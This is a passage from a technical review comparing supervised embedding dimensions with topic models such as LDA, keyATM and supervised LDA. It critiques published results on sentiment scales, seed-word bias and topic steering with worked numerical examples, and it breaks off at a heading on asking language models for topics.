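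There is better evidence that a small number of labels can be enough in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016). Their program, Densifier, rotates the embedding space so that a single coordinate carries a chosen property, such as sentiment. If q is the direction of that coordinate, with length 1, a word's value is q·x. The program searches for the q that maximises

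α Σ |q·(x − x′)| − (1 − α) Σ |q·(x − x′)|

The first sum runs over pairs of words with opposite labels, the second runs over pairs with the same label, and α sets the balance between the two sums. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the remaining coordinates keep the other information in the embeddings.

Rothe and colleagues tested Densifier on data from a public competition to score 1,315 words and phrases by sentiment. They measured agreement with the correct ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Densifier reached 0.654, compared with the competition winner's 0.626. Ignoring ties, Densifier put about 83% of pairs in the right order, and the winner about 81%.

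That version learned from several large sentiment lexicons. When Rothe and colleagues trained it on only 39 positive and 38 negative words, it still reached 0.627, matching the winner. In another experiment, about 300 labelled words were enough for high performance. On Twitter embeddings, the most positive words included *#blessed* and *#happy*, even though the training lexicon contained no hashtags.

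Sentiment may be an unusually easy case, because positive and negative words tend to appear in different contexts. Rothe and colleagues got much worse results for word frequency, with a τ of 0.361 for English and 0.460 for French, even though some test words were also training words. They point out that a rare word can appear in common contexts, so its vector contains little information about its frequency. More labels would not help much, because the embeddings barely encode frequency.

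They also trained only on labelled words among the 80,000 most frequent, since rarer words tend to have poor embeddings. Yerebakan and colleagues' vocabulary was three times that size. With so few labels, holding back a tenth leaves a very small test set. One solution is to leave out a single word at a time. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) used this method with logistic regression on word vectors two years before supervised dimensions appeared.

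### Other languages and other meanings

Yerebakan and colleagues trained a few dimensions on only three keywords each, but they report only the top words, not accuracy. They trained one dimension on *smoking*, *smoker* and *tobacco*, then applied it unchanged to German and Dutch embeddings aligned with the English ones so that translations have similar vectors. The top German words included *Raucher* (smoker), *geraucht* (smoked) and *Zigaretten*, and the Dutch ones included *roken*, *sigaret* and *tabak*. All the words they list are relevant.

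Much of this is due to the alignment. If *Raucher* already lies close to *smoker*, any method that finds the neighbours of *smoker* will find *Raucher* too. Smoking also has direct translations in all three languages. Negation would be a harder test, since languages express it in different ways.

The other three-keyword dimensions were meant to reveal different senses of the same word:

| Keywords | Some of the highest-ranked words |
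|---|---|
| play, bat, run | game, played, runs, running, paly |
| play, script, art | theatre, playwriting, scripts, artwork |
| bat, animal, fly | mammal, bird, insect, flies |

Yerebakan and colleagues call the first list a baseball-related concept, but apart from *game* the words are mostly other forms of *play* and *run*, and one is a misspelling. Words like *pitcher* or *inning* are missing. The second list is more convincing because it includes *theatre* and *playwriting*.

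Even so, the lists don't show that the vector for *play* contains both a sporting and a theatrical sense. *Play* was one of the keywords, so the classifier was trained to accept it. A better test would be to train a theatre dimension on *actor*, *stage* and *script*, then check whether *play* scores highly without being labelled.

*Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019) examined how well classifiers can recover a word's semantic classes from its vector, and found that frequent senses can "swamp" rare ones. Suppose word vectors have one coordinate for sport and another for theatre, and the vector for *play* is 95% sport and 5% theatre before it is scaled to length 1. A theatre dimension with weight 6 and bias −3 then scores *play* at about 0.06, barely above the 0.05 it gives a word with no theatrical sense.

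*Probing for Semantic Classes* also concludes that linear classifiers are not powerful enough for this kind of probing, which is a problem for supervised dimensions because they are linear by design. Yerebakan and colleagues conclude from their lists that contextual embeddings aren't necessary to encode multiple meanings. This seems reasonable for common senses, but the three examples don't establish it for rare ones.

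### Inside the smoking classifier

Yerebakan and colleagues also tested whether supervised dimensions improve a network. Each of the 3,846 sentences in their smoking dataset has the label "current smoker", "previous smoker", "non-smoker" or "unknown". They compared three designs:

- a bidirectional LSTM that reads the word embeddings directly
- the same network with a dense layer of randomly initialised units between the embeddings and the LSTM
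- a version whose dense layer combines random units with supervised dimensions

They averaged each design's F1 over 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Adding the random dense layer helped, and adding supervised dimensions helped further. Adding LSTM layers beyond the second made little difference. They show the gains in a chart but give no figures for them in the text.

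The cause of the improvement is uncertain. The network with supervised dimensions had extra information from the labelled keywords, but Yerebakan and colleagues don't say whether its dense layer was the same size as the random one. A comparison network with the same number of units, started from classifiers trained on arbitrary word lists, would help separate the effect of meaningful concepts from that of a larger layer or a different starting point.

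*Word-Class Embeddings for Multiclass Text Classification* (2019) also adds supervised coordinates to pretrained embeddings. They record how strongly each word is associated with each class, and the paper reports consistent improvements in classification on six datasets with four kinds of network. But these coordinates come from the task's own labels, and one that means "typical of the non-smoker class" could improve accuracy without telling a doctor anything new. The result therefore supports adding supervised coordinates in general more than it supports choosing named concepts.

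Rothe and colleagues tried replacing the original coordinates instead of adding to them. In a network that classified tweets by sentiment, they replaced embeddings of 400 coordinates with 40 or 4 coordinates from Densifier:

| Coordinates per word | F1 | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (original) | 0.623 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.620 | 85 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 178 |

Neither drop in F1 was statistically significant, but the network also received scores from sentiment lexicons, which may have made up for some of what the smaller embeddings lost.

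To check whether the supervised units in the smoking network were readable, Yerebakan and colleagues printed the top words of three supervised and three randomly initialised units after training:

| Unit | Some of its top words |
|---|---|
| Supervised: current | continues, constant, continuous, frequent, ongoing |
| Supervised: family | mother, father, grandmother, dad, grandfather |
| Supervised: negation | cant, wont, no, cannot, nothing |
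| Random start | whiner, meanie, youngling, cranky, tummy |
| Random start | readout, transponder, heading, medium, go-to |
| Random start | help, stabilize, expanding, envision, trillion |

None of the three supervised concepts is smoking itself. This makes sense because the researchers used smoking keywords to select the sentences, so nearly all of them mention smoking. The label depends on words such as *no* and *continues*, and perhaps on whether the smoker was the patient or the patient's mother.

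The supervised lists are easier to name, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared only three units of each kind, and they chose supervised units that were relevant to the task. The random units also have some structure. *Whiner*, *meanie*, *cranky* and *tummy* could all come from a conversation about a grumpy toddler. That theme doesn't help determine whether someone smokes, so the main advantage of the supervised units may be that their themes are relevant to the task.

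Top-word lists from before training, or the share of top words that stayed the same, would show how well the supervised units kept their themes through fine-tuning.

### Describing whole documents

Supervised dimensions can also describe documents, much as topics do. For a document with n words, the value of one dimension is the average score of its words:

(1/n) Σ σ(w·xᵢ + b)

Yerebakan and colleagues trained one dimension for lungs and another for breasts, with 25 positive keywords. They applied both to 15 medical reports: five on lung radiology, five on breast radiology and five on other subjects. They removed very common words such as *the* before averaging. When they plotted the reports by their two scores, the three kinds mostly formed separate groups. One breast report was out of place because it contained the word *chest*, which is also typical of lung reports.

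This experiment demonstrates the method more than it tests it, since counting the words *lung* and *breast* might well separate most of the 15 reports too. The researchers present the experiment under the heading of topic modelling but did not run a topic model on the reports, so it provides no evidence that supervised dimensions describe documents better than LDA does.

Averaging can also let irrelevant words contribute a lot. In a report with 100 words, ten words about lungs might score 0.9 each and the other 90 might score 0.05 each. The average is 0.135, and a third of it comes from words that have nothing to do with lungs. One could reduce this by setting scores below a cut-off to zero, much as Jacovi and colleagues did with weak filter activations.

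Yerebakan and colleagues also plotted the words of one chest report using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. With the original embeddings, they saw no clear clusters. With the supervised dimensions, the words formed groups such as symptoms, diseases and anatomy. However, they coloured each word by its highest-scoring dimension, and those same scores determined where the words appeared on the map, so some grouping by colour was inevitable. Colours based on independent labels would have made a better test.

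### Scales between opposites

A supervised dimension indicates whether a word belongs to a concept, but many properties are a matter of degree, such as how large or dangerous an animal is. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used opposites to build scales for such properties. For size, they took the average vector of *large*, *big* and *huge* and subtracted the average of *small*, *little* and *tiny*. The dot product of this difference with the vector for *horse* estimates a horse's size.

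They compared these estimates with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or sports by danger, with 25 raters for each. The median correlation was 0.47, and the median share of word pairs in the right order was 65%, where chance would give 50%. Results varied a lot, with a correlation of 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. Raters generally agreed with one another, so noise in their ratings does not explain most of the failures.

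Grand and colleagues also tried using only one end of each scale, and the median correlation fell to 0.06. A small example shows why both ends matter. Let the first coordinate stand for size and the second for some property that *big* and *small* share, such as being an everyday word:

| Word | Vector | Dot product with *big* | Dot product with *big* − *small* |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | (1, 3) | | |
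| small | (−1, 3) | | |
| mouse | (−1, 2) | 5 | −2 |
| whale | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

A mouse comes out larger than a whale when the words are compared with *big* alone, because *mouse* and *big* are both everyday words. Subtracting *small*, which is also an everyday word, cancels this similarity and leaves size.

Random negatives should cancel out whatever the keywords share with words in general, but not what *big* shares with *small*. A dimension trained on *big*, *large* and *huge* against random words would therefore probably find words about size, including *small*, instead of words for large things. To get a scale from small to large, the person has to label words like *small* as negative.

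Erk and Apidianaki used the same ratings to find out whether human judgements can improve a scale built from opposites. They searched for a direction f that minimised

α × (error in predicting the ratings) + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine of f with the scale from opposites)

In the best version, they also added the seed words to the training data with extreme ratings. The table shows the share of word pairs each method put in the right order, averaged over the combinations of category and property:

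| Source of the dimension | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ratings and opposites | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

GloVe embeddings are static, like fastText's. The combined method was best with all three models. It helped most where opposites had failed. The worst fifth of the scales improved by 27.3 percentage points on average, and the best fifth by only 1.7. The combined method was sometimes slightly worse for the formality and complexity of words, where opposites already worked well.

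Part of this improvement may come from the way Erk and Apidianaki measured it. They compared each test word with the training words as well as with other test words, and the combined method had been trained on the training words' ratings. In a category of 50 words with ten held out for testing, a method that placed the training words perfectly and put every test word in the middle would order about 72% of the pairs correctly, without using any information about the test words. The figures for BERT and RoBERTa are no higher.

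The prediction errors support the same conclusion. The ratings have a variance of 1, so predicting the average for every word gives a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's error was 0.7 with GloVe, but about 2 with BERT and RoBERTa. The improvement with GloVe therefore seems real but smaller than the table suggests, and the evidence of improvement with BERT and RoBERTa is weak.

Contextual models also had no clear advantage in Grand and colleagues' tests. The median correlation was 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, an earlier contextual model, compared with 0.47 for GloVe and 0.41 for fastText. But when words are rated in isolation, a contextual model has little context to use. Erk and Apidianaki averaged each word's BERT vectors over many sentences, which merges the word's senses much as a static embedding does. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well a dimension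 works when it scores each occurrence of *bat* in its own sentence.

### How much depends on the seed words?

All these methods depend on the words a person supplies. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words for *Bad Seeds* from 18 influential papers that measured social bias in text. One set for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*. Researchers who used this set to test whether a text associates women with housework would find an association they had built into the seeds. A set for unpleasant things included *cancer*, which some texts may mention more often in connection with certain groups.

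Seed sets with the same purpose can also produce different results. Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close several published lists of words for women were to words for unpleasant things. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but the results for history and biography varied so much that a researcher could reach different conclusions about the two genres depending on the list.

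In a small smoking dictionary, one ambiguous keyword can have a similar effect. *Smoke* also appears in text about fires and barbecues, so including it may move the centre of the cap towards *chimney* and *brisket*. Each keyword in a list of three determines about a third of the positive side, while one bad keyword in a list of 1,000 has little effect unless the whole list reflects the same misunderstanding.

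Some methods also depend on how people pair the seeds. Antoniak and Mimno studied a method that takes the difference between the words in each pair, such as *man* and *woman*, and finds the main direction among these differences. Shuffling the gender pairs weakened the clear gender direction, but shuffling the social class pairs made the main direction explain more of the variation. Supervised dimensions avoid this problem because logistic regression does not use pairs. Grand and colleagues' averages avoid it too, because the average of all the differences is the same however one pairs the words.

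Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where seeds come from, checking their frequency and part of speech, comparing them with alternative sets, and publishing the full list with the reasons for it. Erk and Apidianaki describe another check from earlier work, which is to leave out one seed, build the scale from the others, and see whether the omitted seed lands nearer its own end. This can catch a stray word like *smoke*, but not a bias that all the seeds share.

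The labelling rounds in the 2020 method also offer some protection, because an expert sees *chimney* near the top of the list and can reject it. They are less useful for finding missing words. If every seed concerns cigarettes, words for chewing tobacco may score too low for the expert to see. Starting again from different seeds and comparing the two lists would help reveal such gaps. If two doctors independently choose seeds for smoking and only one list contains *snuff*, they can decide whether the concept should include it.

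## How does a topic model find its topics, and can it be told which to find?

LDA finds topics by repeatedly assigning each word in a collection to a topic. It favours topics that are already common in the document and topics that already contain the word. A small subject can therefore lose its words to a broader topic, much as Yerebakan and colleagues suspected, although this depends on the collection as well as the subject's size. People can influence which topics appear by supplying labels, facts about the documents or seed words. Seed words are the most direct method, but they fail if they rarely occur in the relevant documents.

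### Assigning words to topics

LDA is based on an unrealistically simple account of how documents are written. Each document has its own topic shares, which add up to 1. For each word, an imaginary writer picks a topic at random according to these shares, then picks the word at random according to that topic's word probabilities. Word order doesn't matter. Using this account, the program searches for topics and shares that would make the actual documents likely.

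The program is given only the words, so it has to infer the topics from them. One common method, collapsed Gibbs sampling, begins by giving every word in every document a random topic. It then takes one word, ignores its current topic, and draws a new topic for it based on the topics assigned to all the other words. Once it has done this for every word, it makes another pass. In *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*, Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020) made 3,000 such passes through 4,421 bills from the US Congress.

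For word w in document d, the chance of drawing topic k is

p(topic k) ∝ (n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

The sign ∝ means that the program computes the right-hand side for every topic and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The counts leave out the word being reassigned.

- n_dk is the number of words in document d that currently belong to topic k.
- n_kw is the number of times word w belongs to topic k in the whole collection.
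- n_k is the number of words of any kind that belong to topic k.
- V is the number of different words in the vocabulary.
- α and β are small constants that leave every topic and every word some chance, even when a count is zero.

The first factor measures how common the topic is in this document, and the second how often the topic uses this word. Suppose the word is *stenosis*, the narrowing of a passage such as a blood vessel, and only two topics are plausible. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and V = 5,000, the update looks like this:

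| | General medical topic | Cardiac topic |
|---|---|---|
| Words in this report (n_dk) | 30 | 2 |
| Occurrences of *stenosis* (n_kw) | 50 | 20 |
| All words in the topic (n_k) | 10,000 | 500 |
| First factor | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| Second factor | 50.01 / 10,050 = 0.0050 | 20.01 / 550 = 0.0364 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.076 |
| Probability | 66% | 34% |

*Stenosis* appears about seven times as often in the cardiac topic as in the general one. But this report has about 14 times as much of the general topic, so the model will probably assign *stenosis* to the general topic.

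### Would heart disease get its own topic?

Yerebakan and colleagues argued that LDA might group medical words into one topic but would be unlikely to give cardiovascular disease its own topic. They added that asking for more topics would make the desired ones worse and produce many unwanted ones, but they did not run a topic model to check these claims.

The update partly supports them. When a general report mentions *stenosis* in passing, the word usually goes to the general topic. That raises the general topic's count for *stenosis*, so the next passing mention is slightly more likely to go there too. But if the report had five words in the cardiac topic instead of two, *stenosis* would go there 55% of the time. A cardiac topic could therefore survive in an archive with a fair number of cardiology reports, even if most reports were about something else. It would be less likely to survive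 in an archive where each chest report has only one line about the heart.

LDA can mix a small subject with another one, as it did in the bills that Eshima and colleagues analysed. Human coders had sorted the bills into 21 policy categories, so the researchers asked for 21 topics, using a version of LDA that gives very common words less weight. Only 52 of the bills (1.18%) were mainly about immigration, and LDA combined their vocabulary with that of crime in one topic. Its top words included *alien*, *immigration*, *attorney*, *crime* and *court*.

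LDA also found no recognisable topic for labour or foreign trade, with about 110 bills each, but produced two topics for transport, which had 191. One has top words such as *highway*, *motor* and *rail*, and the other has *air*, *vessel* and *airport*. Eshima and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one for someone who wants to measure foreign trade. But separating roads and railways from aviation and shipping is a sensible way to divide the bills, even though it differs from the division in the coders' handbook.

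A large category doesn't guarantee a good topic either. Government operations was the largest, with nearly a fifth of the bills, but its best-matching topic consisted of words that any bill might contain, like *congress*, *house*, *senate* and *committee*.

Allowing more topics could help LDA find a cardiac topic. If the general and cardiac topics above were merged, *stenosis* would make up 70 of 10,500 words, or 0.7%, whereas it makes up 4% of the separate cardiac topic. Splitting the merged topic would therefore make the cardiac reports easier to predict, so fitting LDA favors the split. But if two clinics use different templates for thousands of reports, splitting the topic by template would improve the prediction of far more words. A cardiac topic might appear only after several such splits, so the complaint about unwanted topics is plausible.

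Eshima and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Catalinac fitted LDA with 69 topics to Japanese election manifestos and identified 66 as policy topics. The main problem with using so many topics was overlap rather than meaningless topics. When Eshima and colleagues matched the topics to questions from a survey of candidates, most of the topics fell under just 16 broader subjects. A researcher can merge overlapping topics afterwards, but Eshima and colleagues argue that deciding what a topic means after seeing the results makes a study less objective.

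### Topics share a fixed total

A topic model divides a fixed total of probability among the words in each topic and among the topics in each document, but supervised dimensions have no such total. The division among words is easiest to see in a topic model that uses word embeddings, such as the one Dieng and colleagues proposed in 2019. In that model, a topic is a direction t in embedding space, like a supervised dimension. The model calculates the probability of a word with vector x by dividing exp(t·x) by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary.

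The earlier sports unit has weights (6, 0) and bias −3. We can use the same weights as a topic and add a fourth word, *pitch*, with the same vector as *ball*.

| Word | Supervised dimension | Topic | Topic after adding *pitch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| bat | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| fly | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| pitch | 0.95 | | 0.46 |

The words are in the same order in every column, but adding *pitch* nearly halves the topic's probability for *ball* and doesn't change the supervised dimension's score for it. Yerebakan and colleagues object that the embedding version is still unsupervised, so nobody chooses the directions.

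LDA's topics also depend on one another, because the model assigns each occurrence of a word to one topic at a time. If 20 occurrences of *stenosis* go to a new cardiac topic, the other topics have 20 fewer between them. Someone who refits LDA with one more topic therefore has to read all the topics again, whereas adding a supervised dimension leaves the others unchanged.

This dependence has an advantage that Yerebakan and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a sports topic and an animal topic use *bat* equally often. In an article with eight other words assigned to the sports topic and one to the animal topic, the update assigns *bat* to the sports topic with probability 8.1 / (8.1 + 1.1), or 88%. The two supervised units, by contrast, still score *bat* at 0.78 each. Although LDA is much older and simpler than BERT, it does use context, but only at the level of the whole document.

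The drawback is that a topic model must assign every word to some topic, including template text, misspellings and filler, which may crowd out more informative words. A supervised dimension can give such uninformative words a low score. In the chest report that Yerebakan and colleagues plotted, the words that scored below one half on every dimension were mostly very common words for which nobody had trained a classifier.

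### Why two runs give different topics

Gibbs sampling starts by assigning words to topics at random, and early chance imbalances can grow. Suppose two topics are the same size and equally common in a report, and the random start has assigned *stenosis* to the first topic six times and to the second four times. The next occurrence then goes to the first topic with probability 0.60. If it does, the count becomes seven to four, and the occurrence after that is slightly more likely to go to the first topic too.

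Chance affects which words end up together in a topic, which is a more serious problem than its effect on how the topics are numbered. *Stenosis* can refer to a heart valve or to the spine, so it might settle in a topic with *aortic* and *valve* in one run and with *lumbar* and *disc* in another. Either arrangement can be stable, because the sampler moves one word at a time and, to reach the other, would have to pass through many in-between states that fit the documents worse than both.

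Eshima and colleagues ran LDA on the bills from five random starting points. The starting point noticeably affected how well the topics matched the coders' categories. The researchers reported the run with the median performance because they could not easily average the five. Topic 3 in one run may correspond to topic 17 in another, and some topics may have no counterpart. The topics from a single run of LDA are therefore best treated as one possible division of the collection. An easy precaution is to rerun the model a few times and keep the topics that recur.

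### Using labels to steer topics

Many collections come with labels, such as the star rating of a review. Supervised LDA, which Blei and McAuliffe introduced in 2007, gives each topic a weight and predicts a document's rating by averaging the weights in proportion to the document's topic shares. During training, an assignment of words to topics is more likely if it fits the words and brings the prediction closer to the real rating.

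Suppose a 20-word review has 14 words in a food topic with weight 4.5 and six in a waiting topic with weight 2. The predicted rating is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.75. If the real rating is 3, moving one word from food to waiting lowers the prediction to 3.625. With a rating variance of 1, that improvement multiplies the odds of the move by only about 1.09. In the *stenosis* example, the difference in the word's frequency between topics changed the odds sevenfold. A single label has little influence compared with the words, so supervised LDA may find topics that have little to do with the rating.

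Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2015), in *Is Your Anchor Going Up or Down?*, found a faster way to use labels. They started from an unsupervised method built on anchor words, each of which points to a single topic. *Wicket*, for example, almost always means cricket, while *pitch* and *bat* could belong to other topics too. The method represents each word as a row of probabilities, one for each other word's chance of appearing in a document that contains it. The words whose rows lie at the corners of the whole set become the anchors, and the method models every other word as a mixture of them.

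Nguyen and colleagues added columns for the labels. Each new entry is the share of documents containing the word that have a given label. A small example with invented numbers shows why this changes the anchors:

| Word | Chance of *rice* | Chance of *fries* | Share with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| burger | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| awful | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In the first two columns, the values for *awful* are exactly halfway between those for *sushi* and *burger*, so the word doesn't require a separate topic. In the third column, the halfway value would be a five-star share of 0.50, but the actual share for *awful* is 0.05. When the method includes this column, *awful* lies outside the line between the other two words and can become an anchor.

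The task was to separate five-star reviews on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Yelp from the rest. With 20 topics, adding the labels raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.71 on Amazon and from 0.74 to 0.77 on Yelp. The Yelp figures are only a few percentage points better than always answering "fewer than five", which would be right about 72% of the time because only 27.7% of the reviews had five stars. The new method was more accurate than plain LDA on all three datasets, and about two percentage points better than supervised LDA on average.

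The difference in speed was much larger. Supervised LDA took 20 hours to train on about 115,000 TripAdvisor reviews, and plain LDA took more than two hours. The supervised anchor method trained in three minutes, or 26 minutes including the time to build the table of word statistics and work out each review's topic shares.

Plain LDA still had the most coherent topics by an automatic score. Supervised LDA's topics were slightly less coherent, and they got worse as the number of topics grew. Anchor topics also scored lower than plain LDA's, but their scores were about the same with or without labels, so the loss of coherence seems to come from the anchor method rather than the supervision.

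Using labels to guide a topic model can also make it lose topics, and a coherence score can't measure that loss. Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of topics fixed, so each new topic replaced an old one. On Yelp, adding labels replaced topics anchored by *wine*, *hour* and *late* with topics anchored by *favorite*, *decent* and *line* (as in waiting in line). On Amazon, topics for "frustrating" and "great" products replaced two about headphones. A topic anchored by *great* comes close to label leakage, since it mostly repeats that the reviewer liked the product. The topic about waiting is more useful because it gives a reason for a low rating.

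The method also has trouble with rare words, which tend to have the most extreme rows and whose statistics are unreliable. Obscure words at the top of a dense unit's list are a similar problem. The user therefore has to set a minimum number of documents in which an anchor must appear. A high minimum removes the noise but also rules out good anchors for rare subjects. For example, a word like *stenosis* might identify the cardiac reports perfectly but appear in too few documents to qualify.

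### Topics that predict survival

One remedy for the weak influence of labels is to give them more weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Topic Models with Survival Supervision*, did this for patients. The "documents" were patient records, and the "words" were facts such as having diabetes or a heart rate in a certain range. Their training minimised

topic loss + λ × survival loss

where a larger λ makes prediction matter more. The survival part was a Cox model, which gives each topic a coefficient. A patient's risk of dying at any moment is proportional to e raised to the sum of the topic shares times their coefficients. In the cancer data, a topic that a clinician summarised as "old otherwise normal" had a coefficient of 0.63. A patient whose record belonged entirely to that topic would have e^0.63, or about 1.9, times the risk of a patient entirely in the baseline topic.

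Prediction-constrained training handles the same trade-off differently. The user sets a limit on the prediction error, and the program looks for the topics that fit the words best within that limit. During training, it predicts each label from topic shares estimated from the words alone, just as it will when people use the model on new documents.

Chen and colleagues compared their joint training with a two-step version that first fits an unsupervised topic model and then trains a Cox model on the topic shares. The table gives the concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

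| Patients | Two steps | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory or multiple organ failure | 0.543 | 0.636 |
| Chronic lung, heart or liver disease | 0.536 | 0.559 |
| Cancer | 0.508 | 0.569 |
| Coma | 0.541 | 0.510 |
| Breast cancer | 0.639 | 0.696 |
| Heart transplant | 0.540 | 0.600 |
| Brain haemorrhage (length of intensive care) | 0.537 | 0.639 |

Joint training was clearly better for five of the seven groups. For the coma patients and those with chronic disease, the difference could have been due to chance. In the cancer data, the unsupervised LDA topics captured patterns in the records but were almost useless for predicting survival. The joint models were not very accurate either, and Chen and colleagues warn that their topics would need much more validation before clinical use.

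Topics can be hard to compare by their top words alone. The researchers first gave a clinician the usual list of the most probable features for each topic, and the clinician found it hard to use. The same feature could be among the top 20 in two topics, and the lists made it hard to see how much more probable it was in one than in the other. A coloured grid with a row for each feature and a column for each topic made the comparison easy. A list of clinical measurements is probably harder to read than a list of ordinary words, so the problem may be milder for text, but two LDA topics about medicine can share top words in the same way.

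When the researchers added a penalty that pushed each topic towards using only a few features, the clinician could not tell what the topics meant. Several related measurements often indicate one condition, and the penalty tended to keep one of them and drop the rest. A topic that contains only *fever* is harder to recognise as an infection than one that also includes a high white cell count.

Some topics were also redundant. In the heart transplant data, two of the six appeared to be mixtures of others. Chen and colleagues chose the number of topics by how well the model predicted survival, a measure that does not penalise duplicates.

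### Using facts about the documents

Besides predicting labels, a topic model can use other facts about a document, such as the product a review is about, to set in advance which topics are likely. Plain LDA uses the same constant α for every document. nnLDA, introduced in *Topic Analysis with Side Information* (Fang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), replaces α with a set of values that a small neural network computes from these facts.

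The *stenosis* update illustrates the effect, although nnLDA uses a different training procedure. Suppose the report comes from a cardiology clinic, and the network therefore sets α to 5 for the cardiac topic and leaves it at 0.1 for the general one. The first factor for the cardiac topic rises from 2.1 to 7, and the probability of assigning *stenosis* to that topic rises from 34% to 63%.

Fang and colleagues tested nnLDA mainly on customer comments, with the product's sector as the extra information. When they used the topics to predict customers' ratings, nnLDA's F1 score was higher than plain LDA's by at most 0.032 on the smallest dataset and at most 0.022 on the two larger ones. An older method, which links the extra information to the topics by a simple linear formula, gained almost as much on the smallest dataset (0.030) but at most 0.004 on the others. On the largest dataset for which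 they give times, nnLDA took 191 seconds to train, compared with 138 for plain LDA.

The evidence for better topics is thin. The abstract claims an improvement in coherence, but the paper gives no coherence scores. It lists top words only for artificial comments that the researchers assembled from four bags of words. They also asked doctoral students to compare comments generated by nnLDA and plain LDA. On one dataset the students preferred nnLDA's comments 15 times and plain LDA's 11 times, with 24 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. On another they preferred nnLDA's 22 times and plain LDA's 9 times, with 19 ties, which is more convincing. The real datasets are proprietary, so other researchers cannot repeat these tests.

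This control is indirect. Knowing which clinic a report came from helps separate cardiology reports from the rest, but a person still can't ask for a topic about heart disease in an archive that doesn't record the clinic.

### Giving a topic its seed words

Eshima and colleagues' model, keyATM, lets users name the topics they want and supply a few seed words for each. Users can also leave some topics unseeded so that the model can find subjects they didn't anticipate. Each word in a seeded topic is drawn from the topic's seed list with probability π; otherwise, it is drawn from the whole vocabulary, as in LDA. The model learns π from the documents, so seed words that don't fit the collection can lose influence.

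Suppose a new cardiac topic has five seed words, including *stenosis*, and no documents have contributed to it yet. With the default settings, it produces *stenosis* with probability of about ½ × 1/5, or 0.1. The probability is 1/5,000, or 0.0002, for an empty topic in plain LDA, and 0.005 for the general medical topic above. Other things being equal, the seeds therefore make the model about 20 times as likely to assign *stenosis* to the empty cardiac topic as to the general one.

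Seed words matter far less once a topic is established. For example, a topic might have the same counts as before (500 words, 20 of them *stenosis*), with 60 of the 500 words, including all 20 occurrences of *stenosis*, coming from the seed list. The chance that it gets the next *stenosis* is then 36% instead of 34%. So the seeds mostly affect which topics form, and the documents then determine the details.

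On the bills, Eshima and colleagues took about 20 seed words per topic from the human coders' handbook. keyATM separated immigration from crime, even though immigration was a small category. Its labour topic included *employee*, *benefit* and *compensation*, while the nearest LDA topic had words like *apply*, *tax* and *amendment*. When they compared each bill's topic shares with the category the coders had chosen, keyATM did better than LDA on all of the six categories they examined most closely except government operations. Its results also usually varied less between starting points. Each seeded topic has its name from the start, so the numbering problem disappears.

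Both models had an advantage in the comparison. LDA's topics were given whichever labels made its performance look best, and keyATM's keywords came from the same handbook that the coders followed, so they were probably closer to the right answers than a typical user's would be. Eshima and colleagues report that other selections of keywords gave similar results.

Seeding failed for government operations. Its seeds included *administrative*, *capital* and *collection*, which rarely occur in the bills on that subject, so keyATM's topic filled up with words like *expense*, *remain* and *necessary*. Government operations had more relevant documents than any other topic, while immigration had only 52. Whether the seeds appear in the relevant documents seems to have mattered more than the number of documents. Counting how often each seed occurs before fitting the model would be an easy way to catch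 this problem.

Seeds also made the results less dependent on the number of topics. Eshima and colleagues used the Japanese manifestos again to study whether ruling-party candidates wrote more about national policy after a 1994 electoral reform. They took their seeds from the candidate survey because choosing them from LDA's results on the same manifestos would have been circular. Many of the 16 seeded topics had only one or two seed words.

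keyATM gave much the same results with five, ten or 15 unseeded topics added. In each case, the share of national policy rose sharply at the first election after the reform. With five extra topics, the share rose from about 71% to 90%. A standard model without seeds gave substantially different results for different numbers of topics. keyATM's results also differed when it had no unseeded topics, presumably because everything else in the manifestos then had to go into the 16 seeded ones.

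The model's margins of error do not reflect this sensitivity, because they take the number of topics as given. For the five-topic version, the 95% interval was only about one or two percentage points wide at each of the two elections. Even when an interval is this narrow, adding one more topic can move the estimate well outside it.

Anchored CorEx, short for correlation explanation, uses seed words but doesn't assume LDA's model of how documents are generated. It looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, and the user can increase the weight that ties a seed word to a chosen group. Here "anchor" means a word that a person supplies, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' program finds its anchors itself. Each document gets a separate probability for each topic, and these need not add up to 1, so a report can score highly on both a lung topic and a heart topic, as it could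 with two supervised dimensions.

These methods weaken the claim that making a topic model produce a dedicated heart disease topic is very difficult. Someone who can list seed words for a supervised dimension can give the same words to keyATM. The main difference is where the remaining words come from. keyATM learns them from the collection, so it can pick up one hospital's abbreviations, but it needs enough relevant documents. Only two of the 4,421 bills were about culture, which leaves keyATM almost nothing from which to learn a culture topic. A supervised dimension takes its other words from embeddings trained elsewhere, so it could be built for culture without any bills, but it would miss any abbreviation that the embeddings don't contain.

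### Asking a language model for topics

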